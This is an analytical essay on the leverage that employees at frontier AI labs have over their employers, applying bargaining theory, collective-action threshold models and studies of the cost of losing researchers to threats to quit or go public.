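# Employee leverage at AI labs: reputation, personal ties, and threats to quit or go public

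## What counts as leverage, and who has it

Employee leverage is the power to get an employer to make a change it would rather not make. A small number of companies, called "frontier labs", train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2018, employees of the labs, or of the larger firms that own some of them, have repeatedly asked their employers to end military contracts, strengthen safeguards and slow the development of new models.

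Leverage is the ability to change an employer's decision by making refusal harmful to the employer. A researcher who has tested a new model may think the company should not release it, while executives who have seen the same results want to go ahead. If the researcher's argument changes their minds, that is persuasion, and it would work equally well coming from someone the company could replace tomorrow. If the researcher has formal authority over the release, such as a board vote or a required sign-off, no threat is necessary. Leverage matters when argument has failed and the decision belongs to someone else.

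Outsiders can't easily tell persuasion from leverage. A chief executive may listen to a famous researcher partly because the argument is good and partly because losing that researcher would hurt. In September 2026 some AI workers were urging top executives to pause development, according to a New York Times report carried in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). This is evidence that staff spoke up, but it doesn't show whether the executives had anything to fear from saying no.

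### Four ways to make refusal costly

An insider can have four sources of leverage: personal ties, reputation, the threat to quit and the threat to disclose. "Insider" here means a current employee, or a former one who uses what they learned or earned at the lab.

Personal ties are the least visible form of leverage. An executive who overrules a long-standing colleague risks losing that person's goodwill, and with it the informal help and candour that a fast-moving company depends on. Ties among staff add to their leverage because friends may leave together. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google told reporters about a network of encrypted chats and private dinners where people from the labs discussed the risks of AI and how to organise.

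Reputation gives scientists leverage because recruits, customers and legislators may take a respected scientist's criticism of a lab more seriously than a campaigner's. The lab therefore has reason to avoid provoking such criticism. Labs have also let their scientists build large audiences. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes largely freewheeling policies under which top researchers post their views of the AI race on X.

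A threat to quit gives an employee leverage because the employer would lose money, time and progress if that person left, and a rival might gain by hiring them. Even an employee who is easy to replace can have leverage by threatening to disclose information, since disclosure can lead to an investigation, a lawsuit, lost customers or new regulation. A junior employee with a damaging document may have more of this kind of leverage than a star researcher without one, although contracts and the law restrict what either may reveal.

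An insider who uses any of these also loses something, whether a friendship, a good name, a salary or a legal defence. Executives know this and may conclude the insider is bluffing. A threat is credible when the other side believes the insider will carry it out if the demand is refused.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard terms for these choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, which examines how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and try to change things (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once, which gives voice some time to work. Voice carries more weight when people can leave, because management has something to lose by ignoring them. But when they do leave, the organisation loses the people who were most likely to complain.

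Insiders at AI labs argue about their own position in nearly the same terms. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, helped launch the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in September 2026 and encouraged people still in their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying", according to the Irish Times. Scott Alexander, in *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* (2026), presents the choice as quitting in protest or staying to fight, and argues for staying and organising.

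A lab that recruits on its ideals gets staff who are reluctant to leave but who can also hold it to those ideals. In *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too*, the law professor Andrias reports the usual explanation for why technology workers seldom unionise, which is that they see themselves as professionals on management's side and identify with the company's mission. Only 1.3 percent of workers in US professional and technical services belong to a union. Yet Andrias also points to research suggesting that belief in the mission can encourage collective action, because employees who joined to benefit society feel betrayed by, for instance, a military contract.

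*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applied theories of worker bargaining to people who build AI, when there was still little theoretical analysis of their activism. It uses a definition from labour economics, under which a side has bargaining power if it can make a breakdown in talks harmful to its opponent while avoiding or withstanding the harm to itself. On this account, five factors determine how much bargaining power workers have.

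| Factor | Belfield's assessment for AI workers in 2020 |
|---|---|
| The employer's products | Favourable. Services need constant maintenance, and companies that sell to the public are sensitive to public opinion. |
| The structure of bargaining | Unfavourable. Few workers belong to unions, and non-disclosure agreements limit what they can say, even after leaving. |
| The technology of production | Favourable. The work needs highly skilled people, and a skeleton crew cannot keep it going. |
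| Economic conditions | Favourable. Demand for AI specialists exceeded supply, as their salaries showed. |
| Commitment to collective action | Fairly favourable. Several people had resigned publicly over matters of principle. |

Belfield could also cite a small British survey for the last of these. In it, 16 percent of AI workers had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers overall.

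Belfield was cautious about predicting whether employees would keep their bargaining power. More graduates might loosen the labour market, though demand might grow even faster. A larger workforce might be less cohesive than one whose members had all attended the same few conferences. Employees might also lose bargaining power if labs moved from research to more routine implementation, which needs less skill. Automation could now reduce labs' need for skilled staff even further. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read Anthropic's share prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), takes the company's core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. As a lab gets better at this, it needs to keep fewer people.

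The 2020 paper's framework is stronger than its evidence. Belfield chose the examples, from 2013 to 2019, to illustrate the range of activism, so they cannot show how often activism fails. Belfield also gives a second explanation for the same successes, crediting them to an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts whom decision-makers trust on a technical subject. Such experts get results largely by persuasion. Both explanations fit the events, and Belfield does not try to say how much each contributed.

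### Insiders and the people they have to move

Employees at AI labs are in very different positions. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, by Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, but most claims about employee power concern the few who are star researchers. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI recalls hearing from an accomplished technologist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The figure is anecdotal and the number has since grown, but it helps explain why labs compete so hard for these researchers. Alexander also bases the case for organising on scarcity, arguing that if a dozen top researchers threaten to walk out, the company will want to negotiate regardless of what the law requires. That may well be true of those researchers, but it is little evidence that the other five thousand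 or so employees have similar leverage.

Engineers keep large clusters of chips running and turn research into products. Many have skills that are rare outside the labs, but the labs employ more engineers than leading scientists, so losing one probably hurts less. Policy staff write the company's positions on legislation and deal with officials. They would be easier to replace than a leading scientist, but they know what the company tells governments in private.

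Safety staff study how models fail and how to prevent it, so they are often the first to object, but they may also be the least able to insist. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a group that works on methods for controlling untrustworthy AI, imagined a careless company in which ten employees take the danger of misaligned AI seriously. They have little political capital, so they can propose only measures that need few resources and slow nobody else down. They keep their jobs because tolerating them is easier than firing them. Shlegeris supposed that the ten might get 3 percent of the company's computing power. A commenter with experience at Google thought 0.3 percent more likely, and doubted that any useful safety measure could avoid disrupting other people's work. This is a thought experiment, and conditions vary between labs, but it illustrates how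 the people most worried about a release may not be the ones a lab most needs to keep.

Employees have to contend with the chief executive, the board and the investors, whose powers differ from lab to lab. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that an internal advisory group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A non-profit foundation appoints and removes OpenAI's directors, and the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

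Anthropic became a publicly traded company in November 2026. Its founders together hold 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, appoints four of the seven directors. It is less clear who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a specialist in AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board.

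Investors do not normally make decisions about individual models, but they supply the capital, and a chief executive who gives in to staff may have to answer to them. The Brookings essay concedes that perhaps no single employee can stop a release, since training a model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more and the leaders control those budgets.

Pay in shares complicates the division between the two sides, because it makes employees part-owners. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly sets aside $50 billion for employee stock program* puts the staff's stake at about 26 percent of OpenAI, including shares the company had only set aside. This stake does not give them control, because the foundation still chooses the directors. Anthropic's staff have a little formal authority through special shares that carry votes on certain matters and are allotted almost entirely in proportion to what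 employees have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

More importantly, shares affect whether employees can afford to carry out their threats. Shares usually vest, or become the employee's own, in stages, and a person who leaves early gives up whatever has not yet vested. Going public also costs insiders money, since a scandal lowers the value of the shares they already own. But an employee who has been able to sell vested shares may be rich enough not to need the job, which makes a threat to resign easier to carry out. Labs adjust these terms as they compete for staff. Jacobs reports in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI dropped its rule that new employees wait at least six months before any shares vest, and so gave up a standard way of limiting turnover.

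### How to judge a case

Whether leverage worked in a given dispute depends on the answers to five questions.

1. What did the insiders demand? A request to drop one contract is easier to check afterwards than a request to take safety seriously.
2. What would it have cost the company to give way? Small concessions are weak evidence of power.
3. What loss did the insiders threaten, openly or by implication? If there was none, the case is probably one of persuasion.
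4. Did the executives believe the threat?
5. What changed, and what else could explain it? Only a change in what the company does counts as a concession. A sympathetic statement or a promise does not.

The last question is the hardest to answer, because employers seldom say why they changed course. Curi reports that OpenAI researchers and other employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. A company spokesperson said that OpenAI bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the labs told Curi that executives had come to regard some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three accounts may be partly true, and none of the people giving them is neutral. Employees who want to recruit colleagues to a campaign gain from claiming a victory, while a company that admits it yielded to pressure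 invites more demands.

A deeper problem is that the public mostly sees open letters, angry resignations and leaks. If the researcher with doubts about a model mentions another job offer to the chief executive and gets a two-month delay, neither of them has much reason to tell anyone. If the chief executive refuses and the researcher backs down, both will probably stay just as quiet. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), for example, drew on internal Slack messages, and without them there would have been much less evidence of the dispute.

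Departures show the same gap. In the discussion beneath Shlegeris's essay, one participant had talked with many people who left leading labs because they thought the labs weren't cautious enough, and said most had not directly criticised the company afterwards. Others replied that around six people had left OpenAI with pointed public messages, but disagreed about what some of them had meant. One person who had left said that distrust of the leadership was a significant reason but bad safety policies were not. Another commenter noted that, as a reason for leaving, a safety objection sounds better than a poor performance review. So even a public resignation does not settle why someone left, and non-disclosure agreements keep some other people's accounts private.

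Some leverage may work without any dispute. An OpenAI investor told Curi that the heads of AI companies have to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best researchers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus named the loss of key staff as a risk, although companies list that risk so routinely that its inclusion proves little. If executives do plan around what their scientists will tolerate, they drop some projects before anyone objects, leaving no demand, threat or concession for a reporter to find.

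Observers underestimate what insiders can do when successes go unreported or when leaders make decisions in anticipation of employee pressure, and overestimate it when failures go unreported. Nobody knows which group of missing cases is larger, so the success rate of known campaigns can't be used to estimate the odds that a new one will succeed.

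## What bargaining theory predicts

We can work out some of the odds that a threat will succeed from what each side stands to lose, but we can't learn them from publicly known campaigns. Economists have studied threats in wage talks, property sales and extortion for decades, and their models show what an employer would have to believe before giving way. The models leave out much, including pride, anger and honest mistakes about the stakes.

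### When an employer should give way

Suppose a researcher tells a lab's chief executive to change a policy or lose a valued member of staff. If the chief executive refuses, the expected cost is the loss multiplied by the chance that the researcher really leaves. If the chief executive agrees, the lab bears the cost of the change, and the researcher may still leave for some other reason. An employer that weighs only these costs should concede when

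**(p − q) × L > C**

where

- *p* is the probability that the insider carries out the threat after a refusal;
- *q* is the probability that the same harm comes even after a concession;
- *L* is the employer's loss if the harm comes;
- *C* is the cost of conceding, including the precedent it sets.

Both probabilities matter because neither side can fully trust the other. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) models a threatener who can't commit to act if the victim refuses, or to hold back if the victim pays. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the threat fails, because the victim knows the threatener would gain nothing by acting. In the inequality, *p* is then close to zero, so the size of the loss doesn't matter.

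Conceding to an employee can harm a lab more through the precedent it sets than through the concession. A lab that delays one model at a researcher's request may face the same request before the next release. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that the advantage goes to a party that can point to many other negotiations in which a concession would hurt it. At a lab, that party is usually the employer, which deals with thousands of staff over many years, while most employees will make such a demand once or twice in a career.

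### A worked example

The numbers in this example are fictional and only illustrate the inequality. A senior researcher's departure would cost a lab $20 million in recruitment, delay and lost progress. The chief executive thinks the researcher is 50 percent likely to leave if the lab refuses the demand and 10 percent likely to leave even if it concedes. Conceding therefore lowers the chance of departure by 40 percentage points, which saves the lab an expected $8 million.

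The researcher first asks the lab to require an extra outside test before each release. The test would cost $2 million and the precedent another $1 million, so the lab should agree. Next the researcher asks for a two-month delay to a new model. This would cost $150 million in lost revenue and $50 million in precedent, so the lab should refuse. Greater determination by the researcher would not change this. Even if the researcher were certain to leave after a refusal and certain to stay after a concession, the lab would lose $20 million by refusing and $200 million by agreeing.

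Thirty researchers then demand the same delay together. Their departure would cost the lab $900 million, more than thirty times the $20 million cost of losing one researcher, because the colleagues who could have covered for that person would be gone too. The chief executive doubts the group will stay united, and puts the chance of a walkout at 40 percent if the lab refuses and 10 percent if it concedes. Conceding to a group also sets a more expensive precedent.

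| Fictional figures | One researcher, extra test | One researcher, two-month delay | Thirty researchers, two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if they leave (*L*) | $20 million | $20 million | $900 million |
| Chance they leave after refusal (*p*) | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Chance they leave after concession (*q*) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected loss that conceding avoids | $8 million | $8 million | $270 million |
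| Cost of conceding (*C*) | $3 million | $200 million | $225 million |
| Lab's better choice | Concede | Refuse | Concede |

The group wins by a small margin. If thirty departures cost only $600 million, or if the chief executive put the chance of a walkout after a refusal at 30 percent instead of 40, conceding would reduce the expected loss by only $180 million, and the lab should refuse.

The two sides can also compromise if the demand can be divided. The two-month delay costs the lab about $2.5 million a day, not counting the cost of any precedent. If it is worth $8 million to the lab to keep a lone researcher from carrying out a threat, the researcher might get a three-day delay.

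### What another job offer is worth

The inequality gives the most an employer would pay to avoid a threat, but the employee may get less. Economists often estimate how much the employee will get with the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. When the sides can divide money freely and bargain on equal terms, each receives what it would get without a deal plus half of the total gain from the deal.

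The predicted pay depends heavily on what counts as the fallback. Suppose a researcher's work is worth $10 million a year to a lab that has nobody else for the job, and a rival offers $4 million. If the fallback is what each side would get by ending the talks, the researcher should receive $4 million plus half of the remaining $6 million, or $7 million.

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) called this a naive use of the theory, because the researcher isn't earning the rival's salary while the talks continue. Without a rival offer, two equally patient sides would split the $10 million evenly, and the researcher would get $5 million. The lab can therefore ignore a threat to accept a rival offer of $4 million. If the rival offers $6 million, the lab has to match it but doesn't have to add half of what remains. An alternative affects the bargain only if the person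 would take it, which economists call the outside-option principle. Binmore and colleagues tested both predictions in an experiment, and theirs did well against the conventional one.

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of an employee who demands a raise by citing an offer of £65,000, and an employer who replies that the employee already earns £65,001.

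Later theorists have found exceptions to the outside option principle. *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* finds that it holds in one class of equilibria, but that other equilibria allow a wide range of prices. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a worker who already has a better offer. If both sides are patient, they can settle on any wage between that offer and the whole available gain, and sometimes the worker leaves. So a researcher with a better offer may get more than a match, but is also more likely to leave than the simple principle implies.

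An insider's threat to quit over a safety measure is empty unless they would rather leave than stay at a lab that has refused it. Pay is only part of that comparison. A researcher offered twice the salary elsewhere may still prefer this lab's computers and colleagues. Another may have a worse offer but find it intolerable to work on a model they consider dangerous. If the executives believe this, the moral objection strengthens the threat just as a better outside salary would.

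Threats to end a relationship are often hard to believe when both sides gain a lot from continuing it. Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, use the example of General Motors and its union. The workers don't seriously consider resigning for good, and the company doesn't consider replacing all of them. The wage depends instead on what each side would lose in a strike. Muthoo calls a party's payoff during a dispute its "inside option". Lab employees who stay in their jobs but decline to help with a disputed project may therefore put more pressure on executives than colleagues who threaten to leave.

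Impatience weakens a bargainer, so a lab racing a rival to release a model is in a weaker position. But *Wage bargaining with time varying threats* finds that the long-run threat largely determines a wage settlement. If the lab could manage without the objectors a month after the launch, they may have less power in launch week than they appear to.

### Making a threat believable

Once an employer has refused a demand, resigning usually hurts the employee and no longer affects the decision. A sensible employee might then stay, and a sensible employer knows this. Schelling argued that bargainers can gain power by giving up some of their freedom to back down. For example, a buyer willing to pay $20,000 for a house could make an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost the buyer more than the house is worth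 to them, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

Insiders have weaker ways to commit themselves to a threat. A researcher can tell colleagues, or the public, that they will resign if the lab releases a model without a certain test, and would then lose face by staying. Money from shares already sold or from a common fund also makes the threat more credible. Schelling noted that unions that pool their strike funds reduce each union's visible reason to avoid a strike. According to Muthoo, a public commitment strengthens a bargainer only if backing down would do them enough harm. When both sides have made such commitments, they may reach a stalemate that neither wanted.

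Publicity also makes it harder for the employer to concede. A chief executive who agrees to a private request can present the change as the company's own idea. After a public ultimatum, the same change looks like surrender and invites more demands, so *C* rises along with *p*. Schelling thought that a party about to concede needs an excuse that makes the concession look consistent with its earlier position. Insiders who want a result more than a visible victory should probably leave the employer such an excuse.

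A vague threat is easier to back out of, and employers know this. Schelling advised tying threats to visible acts and leaving little room for discretion. A researcher who promises to resign if the model ships before the outside testers report will find it harder to reinterpret that promise than one who promises to leave if the lab "stops taking safety seriously". Schelling also recommended breaking a large threat into smaller ones where possible. A resignation can't be divided, but a researcher could withdraw from one project and then from another, showing resolve while losing little each time.

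### Quitting and disclosing

A person can quit a given job only once. Afterwards they have no work to withhold, and without access to internal systems and meetings, they can't see whether the lab keeps its word. But a deal to stay is fairly easy for both sides to enforce. The lab can see that the researcher is still at work, and can offer shares that vest only if the researcher remains.

A deal to stay silent is much harder to enforce. An insider who has won a concession still has the information, so they may return with another demand or publish after a later quarrel, and nobody can undo a disclosure. Schelling compared this to the problem of a kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner. The kidnapper and the prisoner both want the prisoner to promise silence, but neither can find a way to make the promise believable. In the inequality, *q* is high and the employer gets little for its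 concession.

Shavell and Spier also studied threats that a person would benefit from carrying out but could carry out only once. If the dealings between the two sides have a fixed end, the victim pays nothing and the threatener acts. If they can go on indefinitely, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the prospect of the next payment keeps the threatener from acting. This suggests that a lab would have more reason to trust an insider to stay silent in return for a concession the lab must keep renewing, such as regular access for outside testers, than in return for a one-time concession.

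Insiders with strong consciences have little leverage if they would probably disclose real danger even after the lab made a concession. Suppose that disclosing evidence of a dangerous model would cost a lab $500 million, and that an insider who feels bound to warn the public has a 90 percent chance of disclosing if the lab refuses their demand and an 80 percent chance if it concedes. Conceding would then reduce the lab's expected losses by only $50 million.

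By contrast, an insider who cares only about personal gain has trouble making a believable threat to go public. In one of Muthoo's examples, a corrupt policeman catches a thief with a million stolen dollars. The policeman gains nothing by reporting the thief, so the two split the money evenly, and the severity of the thief's punishment doesn't affect the bribe. Similarly, threatening to release even a very damaging document achieves little if the employer knows that the insider would rather keep quiet.

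A threat to disclose is strongest when the concession would remove the reason to disclose. If the evidence concerns a fault in an unreleased model and the lab fixes the fault, the insider has much less to warn about. The chance of disclosure after a concession might then fall from 80 percent to 20 percent, and conceding would save the lab $350 million. Insiders are therefore likely to have more success getting a lab to correct a continuing danger than trading silence about past misconduct for an unrelated favour. Attaching a demand to the threat can put the insider at legal risk.

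Reputation raises *L* for threats to quit, because a famous scientist is harder to replace, and for threats to go public, because more people will hear what they say. A famous scientist may also be more likely to follow through, because many people will notice if they don't.

Personal ties mainly affect what each side believes. An executive who has worked with someone for ten years can often tell whether that person's threat is sincere, which makes sincere threats more credible and bluffs easier to spot. The executive may also trust an old friend's promise of silence, which lowers *q*. But a single ultimatum can end a friendship, and the insider then loses influence and information.

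### Why a group may be worth more than its members

*Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993) models a firm that negotiates with employees one at a time. Either side can end any job before production starts, and replacements take time to train. The firm and each employee split the gain from staying together. If one employee leaves, the firm loses that person's output and has to renegotiate with the others, who may have become harder to do without.

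One of their examples shows why a firm may employ more people than it needs. The first worker produces 6 units, a second adds only 1, and either could earn 2 elsewhere. With one worker, the wage is 4, halfway between 6 and 2, and the firm keeps 2. With both, each worker earns 2⅓ and the firm's profit rises to 2⅓. The second worker adds less than their wage, but hiring them raises profit because the firm now loses less if the first worker quits, so it can pay that worker less.

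Stole and Zwiebel also worked out when employees gain by bargaining jointly. In a simple example, two workers together produce 6 units and could earn nothing elsewhere. If the first departure would cost the firm 2 units and the second another 4, the workers get a total of 2⅔ by bargaining separately and 3 by bargaining as a unit. If the first departure would cost 4 and the second another 2, each worker is already hard to lose, and they get a total of 3⅓ separately but still 3 together.

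Joint bargaining over pay helps employees who can cover for one another and hurts those who are each indispensable. A large team of engineers probably belongs to the first group, while a few specialists who each understand a different essential part of a training run may belong to the second. Policy demands are different because the parties can't always divide them. If losing any one person would hurt the lab less than the smallest useful delay would, even indispensable employees have to act together to get that delay.

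In *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (1996), Stole and Zwiebel equated the wages in their model with the Shapley value, which gives each participant the average of what they add over all the orders in which a group could assemble. *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values* (2015) later showed that their bargaining game doesn't lead to Shapley values, and proposed another game that does. The exact division of the gains therefore depends on the rules of the bargaining.

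### Getting enough people to join

If a threat delays a release, it benefits everyone who wanted the delay, including those who risked nothing. Each employee can therefore hope that others will make the threat, a problem known as free riding. Employees may also be willing to take part but afraid to be among the first.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this fear in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person will. His main example is a potential riot, but he also applied the model to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is dangerous. In a group of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts alone, the person with threshold 1 follows, these two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 take part.

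If one person's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still acts, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends with a single rioter. The two crowds have almost identical views, but an observer who saw only the results would conclude that the first was full of radicals and the second contained one troublemaker.

Participation can jump just as suddenly in less artificial groups. Granovetter took 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As the thresholds become more spread out, participation rises slowly to about six people and then jumps to nearly 100. He also calculated that if crowds of 100 form at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, about half will contain at most one rioter. Two labs with similar staff opinion could therefore have very different campaigns, and a stalled petition is poor evidence that few people agreed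 with it.

Real groups may be less sensitive than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome depend less on small differences in the group. If people sometimes act slightly before their threshold is reached, a gap between thresholds won't necessarily stop everyone whose threshold is above it.

Friendships can help or hurt collective action. Suppose someone will act only when half the crowd has, and 48 of 100 people have joined. If 15 of this person's 20 friends are among the 48, and friends count double, the person sees the crowd as 52.5 percent committed and joins. But when Granovetter simulated friendships in the crowd with evenly spread thresholds, they usually kept people from joining one after another, and the most common result was a single rioter.

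Thresholds also depend on what people have to lose. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to need more company before striking than teachers with it, and lab employees with many unvested shares are probably in a similar position. Yet very large groups do sometimes form, as in 2023, when the vast majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit if Sam Altman didn't return, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

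A conditional pledge can spare employees from having to go first. They promise to act only if a stated number of colleagues sign, and someone they trust keeps the names secret until then. In Granovetter's second crowd, where open action stopped at one person, a pledge that takes effect at three signatures would lead all 100 people to act. The person with threshold 0 and the two with threshold 2 could sign safely, since each would act alongside two others. The person with threshold 3 would then join, followed by the rest in turn.

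A pledge that requires more signatures is a stronger threat and harder to complete. Three signatures are easy to collect, but the lab may prefer losing three employees to making the concession. A higher number may also reduce free riding, because if only just enough people are willing to sign, each of them knows that the pledge will fail without them. If the list leaks before enough people have signed, the signers are exposed without the protection of numbers. Signing doesn't force anyone to quit, so the employer may still doubt that all the signers will go.

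Employees at different labs might need to make such pledges to one another. In a comment on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, someone who helps to make Anthropic's models more capable wrote that they would probably quit if large fractions of people at other labs felt as they did. They stayed because they didn't believe that any meaningful coalition elsewhere was reasoning this way. This person's threshold for quitting depends on what people at other companies do, though we can't tell from one comment how common this attitude is.

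### What employers can do in return

Schelling thought that the best defence against a threat is to act before anyone makes it. A lab can release the model, sign the contract or publish the embarrassing finding before insiders can use any of these as leverage. It can also dismiss a likely organiser. Dismissing a single researcher who plans to quit makes little sense, because it causes the loss the lab wanted to avoid. It makes more sense when that person holds a group together. In the worked example, losing one researcher would cost the lab $20 million, far less than the $225 million concession it would avoid if the dismissal kept the other 29 from acting. But a dismissed employee has less reason to keep quiet.

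Dividing the group may be safer. Executives can meet its members separately and offer the moderates a smaller change, leaving the rest too few to matter. They can also pay the people who would be hardest to replace to stay. Suppose the lab in the example pays five of the thirty researchers $10 million each to stay, and losing the remaining 25 would cost $600 million. If the chance that they walk out is still 40 percent, paying the five and refusing the demand has an expected cost of $290 million. Agreeing to the delay would cost $315 million, including the expected loss from the remaining 10 percent risk of a walkout, so the company would rather pay the five than delay the model.

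Hiring extra staff reduces the loss from any departure, as in Stole and Zwiebel's model. Companies have long prepared for strikes in similar ways. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher's government had the British Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before confronting the miners' union. A lab can't stockpile research as easily, but it can train deputies, insist on good documentation and automate more of the work.

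### Predictions to test

These models lead to some predictions about which threats should work more often. Without those predictions they would be of little use, because the two probabilities are hard to observe, even for the people involved, and any outcome could be explained after the fact.

- Individuals should win cheap changes far more often than costly ones. Only groups, or people whose departure would be exceptionally expensive, should win long delays or the cancellation of large contracts.
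- Threats to quit should work better for people who would clearly rather leave than accept a refusal. A good offer that they would not take should add little.
- Threats to disclose should bring more concessions when the lab can fix the problem in question than when the insider offers only silence.
- Group campaigns should tend either to stall with a few participants or to spread very widely. Secret conditional pledges should make the second outcome more common.
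- Public ultimatums should end in open refusals and resignations more often than private requests do, while private requests should produce more quiet concessions.
- Employers should concentrate dismissals on early organisers and retention pay on people who are hard to replace. As labs find it easier to replace staff, threats to quit should lose force sooner than threats to disclose.

If an easily replaced employee with no damaging information won a long delay, that would be evidence against the model, unless the executives had found the employee's argument convincing.

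## What a lab loses when researchers leave

Economists have measured the employer's loss when someone leaves better than any other part of the bargaining model. Several have studied sudden deaths of employees, because these usually have nothing to do with the employer. Simply comparing firms that people quit with firms where they stay would be misleading, because people often quit firms that are already in trouble.

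### Evidence from sudden deaths

*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) compared about 34,000 small German firms where an employee had died unexpectedly with similar firms where nobody had. After a death, the remaining employees' earnings rose by about 0.6 percent the next year, and they became more likely to stay. This suggests that the firms could not easily hire equally good replacements, because if they could, a death would not have changed what they paid everyone else. The gains went mainly to people in the dead employee's occupation, and were larger where that skill was scarce. When a manager or specialist died, people in other occupations earned less, presumably because their work had depended on the person who died.

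Jäger and colleagues estimated from these changes in pay and hiring that replacing an employee costs between 65 and 278 percent of a year's salary. Employer surveys usually put the cost at about one month's pay, but they count only hiring and training. The higher estimate includes the cost of keeping the other staff and the value of what the lost employee knew. Each further replacement costs more than the one before, which supports the assumption that thirty departures can cost a lab more than thirty times as much as one.

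For a researcher paid $10 million a year, these percentages would give a replacement cost of $6.5 million to $27.8 million. This is a long extrapolation, since the people in the study earned about €27,000 on average and worked at firms with fewer than 30 employees.

Studies of scientists and inventors come closer to the work of an AI lab. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) compared the coauthors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly with similar scientists whose star collaborators had lived. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. Those who worked on the topics closest to the star's lost the most, while the star's connections to funders made no difference. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the coauthors had lost a source of ideas rather than a patron. According to MIT News, the decline began only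 several years after the death. Executives focused on the next release may give little weight to a loss that comes so late.

In *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018) used US tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. Eight years after the deaths, their co-inventors earned 4 percent less than comparable inventors and had 15 percent fewer citation-weighted patents. Other inventors at the same firm showed no such decline. The loss was greater for co-inventors who had worked with the deceased a lot, and Jaravel and colleagues found that a partnership becomes more valuable as the partners gain experience working together. A lab may therefore lose much more when a long-standing team breaks up than when an equally talented person who works alone leaves.

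Employers can make up for some of this loss. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022) examined 845 unexpected deaths of inventors in Germany. Co-inventors as a whole became somewhat less productive, but those who worked for the same employer did not. They were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues argue that the employer needed them to fill the gap, so they could ask for more resources and better conditions. If the same holds at AI labs, a resignation gives the colleagues who stay some leverage, and the best time to ask for a concession may be just after someone else has quit.

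A star scientist's absence can even help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied the fields of 452 life scientists who died early. After the deaths, collaborators published less in those fields, but other scientists published 8.6 percent more articles on average, and an unusually large share of those articles became highly cited. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader who was still alive. A chief executive who thinks a famous researcher is holding back a better approach may not try very hard to keep them.

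A lab can lose more or less from a resignation than from a death. A researcher who threatens to leave gives the lab time to train a deputy and arrange a handover, and former colleagues often keep exchanging ideas after one of them changes employer. But a researcher who resigns can join a competitor and may take part of the team along. Resignations are also less random than deaths, because the people with the best alternatives are the most likely to go. Studies of unexpected deaths can help to estimate the employer's loss, but they can't show whether an employer would believe a threat or give in to it, because no demand came before the death.

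### What an outside offer gets an employee

Economists know more about whether employers raise pay in response to outside offers. Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2025) surveyed 772 German firms for *Bargaining and Inequality in the Labor Market*. Of these firms, 57 percent said they would raise the pay of someone new to the labour market who received an outside offer, and more than 80 percent would do so for experienced staff, managers and people in hard-to-fill jobs. The typical raise was 3 percent for the newest workers, 6 percent for experienced staff and 10 percent for managers. In a linked survey of nearly 10,000 workers, most of those who had received an outside offer turned it down and stayed.

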